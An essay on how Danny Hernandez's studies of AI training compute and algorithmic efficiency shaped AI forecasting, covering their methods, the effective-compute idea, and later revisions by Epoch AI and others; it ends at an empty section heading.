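# How Danny Hernandez's Work on Compute and Efficiency Influenced AI Forecasting

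## Hernandez's two measurements and how they combine

People who forecast artificial intelligence often start from its inputs. A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running examples through the network and correcting it after each batch, a process called training. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. Data and algorithms (the network's design and training method) matter too, but compute is by far the easiest input to count.

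Danny Hernandez co-wrote two studies at the AI company OpenAI that measured these inputs, one on compute in 2018 and one on algorithms in 2020. He had worked on forecasting before he worked on AI. As an early data scientist at Twitch, the video-game streaming company, he built an exercise in which colleagues guessed figures from the company's history and learned how far to trust their guesses. He then advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on attaching forecasts to its grants. In a 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *How quickly is AI advancing?*, he recalls that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, persuaded him around 2016 that forecasting AI was the most good a forecaster could do. He joined OpenAI's Foresight team, which studied large trends in machine learning, and later moved to Anthropic, another AI developer.

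In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hernandez explained why he wanted measurements. He saw two groups talking past each other. One discussed what AI could do at the time and distrusted speculation. The other discussed what AI might do later and thought it the most important technology anyone was working on. A measurement describes the present, which suits the first group, and forecasters can sometimes extrapolate from it, which suits the second. He would have preferred to measure progress directly, as an accountant measures profit, but no such measure existed for AI. He called AI progress one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure, so he used proxies. A count of inputs shows how fast the effort is growing, but a forecaster still has to argue from that growth to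 what the systems will be able to do.

### Counting the compute

The first study, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, came out on 16 May 2018. Hernandez wrote it with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or data centre size, because they thought it was the most likely of the three to track how powerful the best models are. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations.

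Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted operations. A forward pass, in which the network processes one example, takes a fixed number of multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to correct the network and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so they tripled the count. They then multiplied by the number of training examples and the number of epochs, or complete passes over the training data.

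AlexNet is the first point on their chart. This was the network whose accuracy in 2012 on ImageNet, a large image-classification test, set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Its forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, and it trained for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI, presumably working from unrounded inputs, gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

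The second way needs only the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the days of training, and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For GPUs, the graphics chips on which most of these networks trained, Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed a third, from their own experience. AlexNet's creators had reported five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

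2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by about 7 per cent. The gap was larger for a system that searched automatically for good network designs, where counting gave 22 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 31. One machine translation system required a guess. Its production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in the paper, but for one epoch instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times more compute. They therefore scaled the estimate up by the geometric mean, √(10 × 100), or about 32. For most papers they could count directly, and in most cases they also checked with the papers' authors. They aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3.

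From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, OpenAI found that training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. The line of best fit doubles every 3.4 months, which is a little over tenfold a year. Under Moore's law, here the long-running tendency of the computing power that a dollar buys to double every two years, the rise would have been sevenfold. (The post at first gave 3.5 months, a wording that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves.)

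An error by a factor of two or three in one estimate hardly changes a trend this steep. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings. If the estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time between them would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The choice of points matters more. Amodei and Hernandez based the line on 15 systems, chosen for being fairly well known, using a lot of compute for their time and providing enough information for an estimate. They applied the compute criterion loosely, since the chart includes DQN, a network that played Atari games and by their own estimate used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later used a much larger sample and put the doubling time for 2010 to 2022 closer to six months.

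According to OpenAI, the rise came partly from better chips but mostly from researchers finding ways to run more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large ones over the next two years used 10 to 100. This matters for forecasting because a trend that depends on rising budgets ends when budgets stop rising. Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the trend eventually. But the hardware for the largest training runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop in the short term.

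In 2019 four of their colleagues, led by Girish Sastry, added an addendum that used ten older papers to extend the series back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early learning machine. Computer designs varied more then and many papers left out the details, so Sastry's group aimed only to get these estimates to the right order of magnitude. They found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012, close to Moore's law, and then began growing much faster. The booms and busts in AI funding barely show in the series.

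The addendum makes the 3.4-month figure look less like a law. It shows five or six years of very fast growth after half a century of much slower growth, and the data don't indicate how long the fast growth will last. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that Moore's law was the more interesting compute trend for anyone thinking 20 or 30 years ahead.

### Holding performance fixed

Hernandez reasoned that once compute had been measured, the uncertainty lay in the other two inputs. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because researchers usually report it as a record on some test. For example, a new network might label 93 per cent of images correctly where the last one labelled 92. A reader who doesn't know the test can't tell how hard that extra point was to gain, and even a specialist may not know whether it came from a better method or from more compute.

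In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Tom Brown, a colleague at OpenAI, took their measure of algorithmic progress from older parts of computer science. Sorting algorithms all produce a sorted list, so the better algorithm is the one that takes fewer steps. Hernandez and Brown similarly fixed a level of performance and measured how much compute each later network needed to reach it. The less compute it takes, the higher the algorithmic efficiency.

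They set the fixed level at AlexNet's own top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1 per cent, which is how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Every network trained on the same ImageNet images, so better data can't explain the gains. Hernandez wanted the answer in units of compute, like the 2018 result, so that he could combine the two.

Hernandez took open-source versions of well-known image networks, trained each with much the same settings, and noted the epoch at which it matched AlexNet's performance. Multiplying the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs gave the compute used. The standard training schedule cuts the learning rate (the size of each correction) abruptly, and many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the first cut came. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured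 efficiency two- to fourfold.

The most efficient network they found was EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, whose designers supplied its figures. It reached AlexNet's accuracy in 4 epochs where AlexNet had taken 90, and it needed 0.39 billion operations per image where AlexNet, on the same count, needed 0.77 billion:

(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Training to the same accuracy took 44 times less compute than it had seven years earlier, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the hardware 11 times cheaper over the same period. For each network that held the record at some point, Hernandez and Brown also split the gain into two parts, fewer epochs and less compute per epoch. Every figure in the table is a saving relative to AlexNet, and a figure below 1 means an increase in epochs or compute.

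| Network | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Total efficiency rises steadily, but compute per epoch and the number of epochs do not fall steadily. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per epoch as AlexNet, but it needed so few epochs that it used much less compute overall. ShuffleNet got most of its advantage from using less compute per epoch. EfficientNet used more compute per epoch than ShuffleNet but needed far fewer epochs. The smooth curve of halvings therefore reflects a handful of quite different inventions. Hernandez and Brown credit several, including sparser connections between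 layers and automated searches for good designs, but they ran few experiments to separate the effects and offer the list as their opinion.

They had thinner evidence from other tasks. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image network, fell by a factor of 10, halving every 17 months, so the rate did not seem to depend much on the accuracy level they chose. Efficiency improved faster in translation. Seq2Seq, an early neural translation system, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Three years later the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched it about 20 per cent of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 61 times less compute, a halving time of 6 months. In Go, AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute after about a year. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system with 5 times less compute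 after two months, a halving time of 25 days.

Hernandez and Brown warn against treating the Go and Dota figures as the same kind of rate as the image and translation figures. The Go and Dota figures each cover a short period and come mostly from one research group improving its own system, whereas the others reflect work across a whole field. Dota's publisher also changed the game's rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, so some of the first system's training compute went toward adapting to the changes, which the rerun did not require.

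That leaves a halving time of 16 months for one task, with some support from a few others. Researchers had invested heavily in all of these tasks and agreed that they had made progress on them. Hernandez and Brown called it an open question whether the rate holds for other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning. They thought the 44-fold figure was more likely too low than too high, chiefly because it leaves out any efficiency gains AlexNet made over earlier methods.

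### Multiplying the two

If a lab has more compute, and each unit of compute does more, the two gains ought to multiply. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that it took him quite a while to work out what the product meant. The 2020 paper calls it effective compute and defines it with a thought experiment in which researchers scale up the methods of 2012 until they match the systems of 2018. They can use more compute, a larger network, the extra data that such a network needs and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The gain in algorithmic efficiency is the compute this would take divided by the compute needed to train the 2018 systems with 2018 methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than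 in 2012.

For 2012 to 2018 the sum is short:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

The 300,000 is the growth in training compute through 2018, from the first study. The 25 comes from the second study and is the efficiency gain of ShuffleNet v2, the most efficient network by 2018. The second study's headline figure of 44 is for EfficientNet, from 2019, so it doesn't match the period of the compute figure. In his interview with Clearer Thinking three years later, however, Hernandez used 44 for 2012 to 2018. He attributed roughly 40,000-fold growth to spending, 8-fold to Moore's law and 44-fold to algorithms, which multiply to about 14 million.

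Compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, and efficiency grew 25-fold, or fewer than 5 doublings, so compute accounts for roughly four-fifths of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The doubling rates also add. With compute doubling every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16 months, effective compute doubles about every 2.8 months.

Hernandez and Brown understandably call this part of the paper "more speculative than the rest". The 300,000 describes the largest training runs, which in 2018 meant systems like AlphaZero, while the 25 describes image networks reaching a six-year-old standard. Multiplying them assumes that methods for training something like AlphaZero had improved about as much as methods for recognising pictures. Hernandez and Brown restricted the claim to training runs near the 2018 peak, so the 300,000 applies by definition. They thought 25 was probably an underestimate,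 because efficiency had improved faster in translation and games, and because they believed a new capability may represent a hundredfold saving or more when it first appears, which their method doesn't record. That's a reasonable guess, but it still uses a measurement from image recognition to estimate progress in the largest systems.

Koehler, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, asked how Hernandez could call the two effects close in size when one was a factor of 25 and the other 300,000. He answered that 25 was a lower bound, and that the true figure might be 100 or 1,000 times higher in some cases. She also asked whether anyone needed a study to know that the two effects multiply. He replied that if algorithms had improved only twofold in five years, a forecaster could have left them out, but they had improved enough that he thought a model of AI progress based on compute alone was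 "kind of doomed".

### What Hernandez left open

Neither study is a forecast. The 2018 post comes closer, since Amodei and Hernandez warned against being confident that the growth in compute would stop soon, but they added that past trends can't show how long it will last. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown left forecasting out of scope. They wrote that a credible forecast would take substantial work of its own, and that they would rather not attempt one than do it badly. They did say that if efficiency began to improve only about twofold every five years, that would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

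Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the first study showed compute was measurable and worth some attention. He did not think it showed that compute was the most important input, and he said people sometimes drew a more compute-centred view from it than it supported. He was unsure what the study implied about the pace of AI progress. He took it as modest evidence for faster progress, but granted that progress would slow if compute had been driving it and the trend then ended. He was more confident about the study's use to governments, which he thought should give academic researchers large amounts of compute so that they could check the work of industrial labs.

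He also volunteered the best argument he knew against the compute-centred view. Researchers measure progress on problems where they are making progress, and there may be very little on the problems that matter most. Breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer come only every several years, so something really important may look distant once you count how many more it would take. He advised people to give some weight to both views.

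By 2023 he was more willing to extrapolate the trends. He told Clearer Thinking that Moore's law and algorithmic progress would probably continue at their current rates for another ten or twenty years, and that it was safe to base a career move on that expectation. He made an exception for spending on the largest models, which had supplied most of the original 300,000-fold increase in compute. He estimated that growth in this spending had already slowed from about eightfold a year to between twofold and fourfold.

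## Growth in training compute and the charts that track it

The first people to debate OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time accepted the number but disagreed about its implications. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US congressional hearing in 2018 that he expected the growth to continue for another five years. He also used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, might be near. Two guest posts on AI Impacts that year expressed more doubt, and Hernandez helped with both.

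### Early readings

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He used the figure as OpenAI first published it, 3.5 months, which is about tenfold a year. The price of computing was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so by his reckoning the largest experiment cost ten times more every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A company willing to spend $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could then keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could last 5 to 6 years if it spent 1 per cent of GDP, as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only 3 or 4 more. (Carey's footnotes confuse years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year, which makes the deadlines 7 to 9 per cent too late.)

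Carey also asked which milestones the trend would reach before the money ran out. The median estimate he had for simulating a human brain was 10¹⁸ operations a second. Doing that for 18 years, the length of a childhood, takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach by about the start of 2022. He reasoned that an AI with that much compute might match an adult if its learning algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would stay out of reach for decades.

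Training runs have taken much longer to approach that size. The research institute Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, which is still a little short of Carey's milestone.

Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, thought the same data were, if anything, a reason to expect slower progress. If people knew how much AI had improved but had underestimated how fast compute was growing, then they had overestimated how much improvement a given increase in compute produces. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, since faster growth reaches a budget limit sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that in drug development, researchers treat fast-rising spending with steady output as bad news, and he wanted to know why AI should be different.

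Garfinkel allowed that Carey's kind of milestone could supply a reason. Someone would have to estimate the compute that human-level AI needs, show that it would become available before growth stopped, and argue that having it would be nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three. His point about past returns is sound, but it doesn't establish how much progress the next tenfold increase will bring. The expected slowdown also depended on budgets running out soon, and companies proved willing to spend far more than they had in 2018.

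By January 2022, there were several years of new models to compare with the trend line. That month, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also titled *AI and Compute* like OpenAI's post. The report extended the 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated its cost. At the advertised top speed of Google's AI chips, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory, by October 2022. Its cost would exceed the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023 and the whole of US GDP in June 2026.

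Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would also run out, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, and suspected it already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend. Citing Hernandez's second study, they judged that algorithms were improving too slowly to make up for a slowdown in compute. They advised US policymakers to concentrate on training and attracting researchers rather than on outspending rivals on computing power.

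They were right about the break. Their line gives roughly 20 million petaflop/s-days for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 230,000 petaflop/s-days. That is about 80 times less than the line gives, but more than 60 times what GPT-3 used. Compute kept growing quickly after it fell below OpenAI's line, so the break alone only weakly supports advice to rely less on compute.

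### Epoch's revision

Lohn and Musser were still extrapolating from the 2018 trend line. A month later Sevilla and colleagues published a new one, based on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They chose systems using criteria such as having more than 1,000 citations or clearly advancing the state of the art, and used judgement for systems too recent to have many citations. They estimated training compute with OpenAI's two methods, counting operations and multiplying chip time by chip speed. When they didn't know how fully a system had used its chips, they often assumed 10 per cent of peak speed, whereas OpenAI usually assumed a third.

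To allow for errors in the estimates, they multiplied each one by a random factor between a half and two, and refitted the line 1,000 times on random resamples of the data. Compute doubled every 5.7 months from AlexNet in 2012 to early 2022. The 95 per cent interval was 4.9 to 6.7 months, and OpenAI's figure is well outside that range.

When Sevilla and colleagues kept only the systems from OpenAI's own period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, they had 31 models and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI had found with 15. The larger sample therefore doesn't explain the gap. The 3.4-month figure described those five years fairly well but was misleading when people extended it beyond them.

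Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that there was a single trend, which slowed after 2017. The second was that a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, when big companies began to pay for training runs far above the usual size, and that OpenAI's trend line combined them with other models. The table gives doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets. "Large-scale" models used exceptionally large amounts of compute for their time.

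| Models | AlexNet to AlphaZero | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (62) | 5.7 (93) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (24) | 4.2 (47) | 5.7 (72) |
| Large-scale, from late 2015 | 3.0 (7) | 8.7 (15) | 10.7 (19) |

They preferred the second explanation because, without the large models, training compute grew at about the same rate before and after 2017. They also note that Alex Lyzhov had found in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, which was less than a single trend implied. Still, they had first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

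The first row of the table gives some further support to the second explanation. The line for the whole period rises more slowly than the line for either part, so the level must drop between the two parts. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. A slowdown alone wouldn't produce that, but a group of very large systems near the end of the first period would, by pulling up the end of the first line. The drop is still about fivefold without the large-scale models, though, so they can't be the whole explanation.

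Two of these systems, DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used far more compute than other systems of the time. Among the models that set compute records from 2016 on, a straight line explains 66 per cent of the variation with the two programs included and 93 per cent without them. When Epoch AI updated the analysis in 2024, it found that the pair "single-handedly warp the trend" at the frontier, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch treats them as poor examples of modern machine learning because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. AlphaGo Zero is also the endpoint of the 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI reported.

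The 2024 update used three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier, the ten largest models at any given time. In it, Epoch moved partway back to the first explanation. Even without the two Go programs, it found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small relative to the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly by adding GPUs, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

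### The rate now

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year.

In their summary of the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure were "biased towards rapid developments" by about a factor of two. That may sound tolerable, but the factor applies to the doubling time, and the error compounds. Over five years, or 60 months, the two rates give:

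3.4 months: 2^(60 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 205,000-fold

5.2 months: 2^(60 ÷ 5.2) ≈ 3,000-fold

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Five years of growth at OpenAI's rate would have led to a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, over 100 times as much as Grok 4 used. Epoch's slower rate, with a doubling time about one and a half times as long, gives about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 70 times less and within a factor of two of Grok 4. Epoch fitted its rate to these same years, so the match is a consistency check rather than a successful forecast.

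Carey's question about money remains open, although the deadline is now later. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.8 years. The growth in compute comes from using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer training has accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. The outlook on the dashboard is more optimistic, with the trends apparently set to continue through 2030.

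### Whose numbers the charts show

For a time, OpenAI's chart of training compute was the best-known public one. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reproduced the result in full, including the methods. The report also listed Hernandez's doubling time among its highlights, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quoted it from there in an article under the heading "Outpacing Moore's Law".

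The current charts use different data, from Epoch AI's database. The training-compute charts in the AI Index (2026) use a copy from February 2026, and the chart on Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page uses a version from November 2026. An earlier version of the Our World in Data chart, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), cites the dataset as "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning", the name Sevilla and colleagues gave their dataset. The database has since grown to more than 3,700 models.

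Both charts therefore take the quantity they plot and the main methods of estimating it from Amodei and Hernandez, but not the numbers. Of the two methods, Epoch prefers counting operations, because estimating from hardware requires a guess about utilisation.

These methods need information that developers increasingly withhold. Amodei and Hernandez could work mostly from published papers. The AI Index reports that by 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. When neither of the original methods works, Epoch may infer a model's compute from its cost or from its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

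According to Our World in Data, Epoch's "confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3 (about what OpenAI aimed for), but its "speculative" ones may be off by a factor of 31. That is more than two years of growth at the present rate. Forecasters who use estimates derived from benchmark scores to study how performance depends on compute are partly assuming the relationship they want to measure.

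## Algorithmic efficiency and what the 16-month figure measured

A FLOP is the same in every training run, so one chart of training compute can cover the whole field. Algorithmic efficiency has no common unit, so researchers can only measure it for a particular task at a particular level of performance. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time comes mainly from one level of accuracy on one image test. Later estimates of efficiency gains in AI more broadly range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

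### Doubts in the original paper

Hernandez and Brown list the small number of tasks as their first major limitation. They suspected that efficiency would improve at similar rates on other tasks that had received heavy investment and where people agreed there had been progress, but such tasks are a poor guide to tasks without those features.

They also found a precedent outside machine learning, in mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem common in industry. On one benchmark, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for about two decades on fixed hardware. That makes a steady trend in AI less surprising. But this was the fastest progress they knew of in a related field, and they pointed out that the benchmark's designer ran a company that sells one of the solvers.

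The starting point is a little arbitrary too. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 passes through the training images, and the remaining 28 passes added another 0.3 points. If its creators had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold saving instead of a 44-fold one. The halving time would have risen only from 16 months to about 18.

Hernandez and Brown used Go to illustrate their larger worry, that the 44-fold figure is too low because the biggest efficiency gains may come before a capability first appears. They thought that matching AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, only by enlarging DQN, the earlier Atari-playing network, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody ever trained that giant DQN, so this gain can't be measured by comparing real training runs.

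The argument is sound about the direction of the error, but it doesn't yield a better estimate. The amount of uncounted compute savings depends on which old method one imagines scaling up. For brute-force search, the savings are astronomical, and Hernandez and Brown conceded that such a figure might not mean much. They recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

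### Epoch's estimates

In 2023, a researcher presenting Epoch AI's plans called the Hernandez and Brown study probably the most salient analysis of hardware and software progress in modern AI, then asked how much of the gain on ImageNet carries over to other tasks. Some improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting a network's weights, speed up the whole field, but others, such as a better way of preparing ImageNet's pictures, help only with ImageNet. Forecasters need the general rate of improvement, which nobody knew, as far as the researcher could tell.

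By then, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had revisited the image result in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's performance to its compute and data, to about a hundred vision models, treating better algorithms as equivalent to extra compute or data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes 16 months, so the studies are compatible.

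Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve because they distrusted estimates based on a single performance target. An old network can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. They estimate that the choice of target can change the measured rate of progress about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown had tried a second, harder target and found nearly the same rate, but results from two targets are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter.

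In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues extended the approach to text. They scored more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Many later forecasts and policy papers cite this study for efficiency gains of "about threefold a year".

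Ho has since become less sure of the estimate. In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho reports that updated data leave the central estimate unchanged but widen the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

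There is good evidence that the assumption fails. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more compute-efficient than models at the 10th. Progress shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

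### Catching up with earlier models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to escape dependence on any one test. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a year's progress cuts the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

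The weak point is k, which rests on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first two generations give compute savings of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the uncertainty across all three generations ranges from no progress to 50-fold. The formula also assumes that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they lacked the data to test it.

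Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, included in Epoch AI's survey, is higher still. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each level, he drew a line through the models that set successive records for low compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and his weighted average is close to 60-fold.

Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier, since a developer can train a small model on the output of an existing large one. But there are reasons to distrust the number. The individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is too sensitive to its inputs to be very precise. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. Many also "reason" at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use, where this method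 doesn't count it.

Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two very large and inefficient models, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. This mostly answers another objection, that the two models had made catching up look too easy. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the annual fall in the cost of using models, not of training them. The researchers tracked the price of achieving a given benchmark score between April 2024 and late 2025. To isolate technical progress, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep prices near cost, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. After this adjustment, prices fell 3.2-fold a year on a set of hard science questions and 3.3-fold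 a year on competition mathematics.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this result matches the earlier threefold figure for training by coincidence and so does not confirm it. He thinks the cost of use has fallen mostly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

Byrnes is equally doubtful about an estimate from Dario Amodei, Hernandez's co-author on the 2018 study. In 2025, Amodei guessed that efficiency gains had risen to about fourfold a year, from the 1.68-fold a year (the 16-month figure) that his team published in 2020. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some progress twice. If a lab buys more chips, finds that they run less efficiently together and then fixes the problem, it may credit the fix to algorithms, even though the only net change is the number of chips.

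### Better data

Ho's best guess is that the efficiency of training as a whole improves tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate they would differ about a million-fold in efficiency. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. In a survey for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that better data may account for most of the gain.

Ho considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best version of this argument. Millidge compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later Chinese model. Their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger training set with a great deal of synthetic text aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He admits that he is arguing from experience, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new data, with compute fixed,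 to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while switching recipes over the same period reduced it 3.7-fold.

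The measured saving from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 44-fold. So even at one scale, multiplying separately measured gains can overstate the total by a factor of three.

Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also think many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models doesn't measure. Their result supports Millidge for small models and easy benchmarks, but it doesn't settle what happened at the frontier.

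None of this gain is in Hernandez and Brown's figure, since they held the training images fixed.

### Gains that grow with scale

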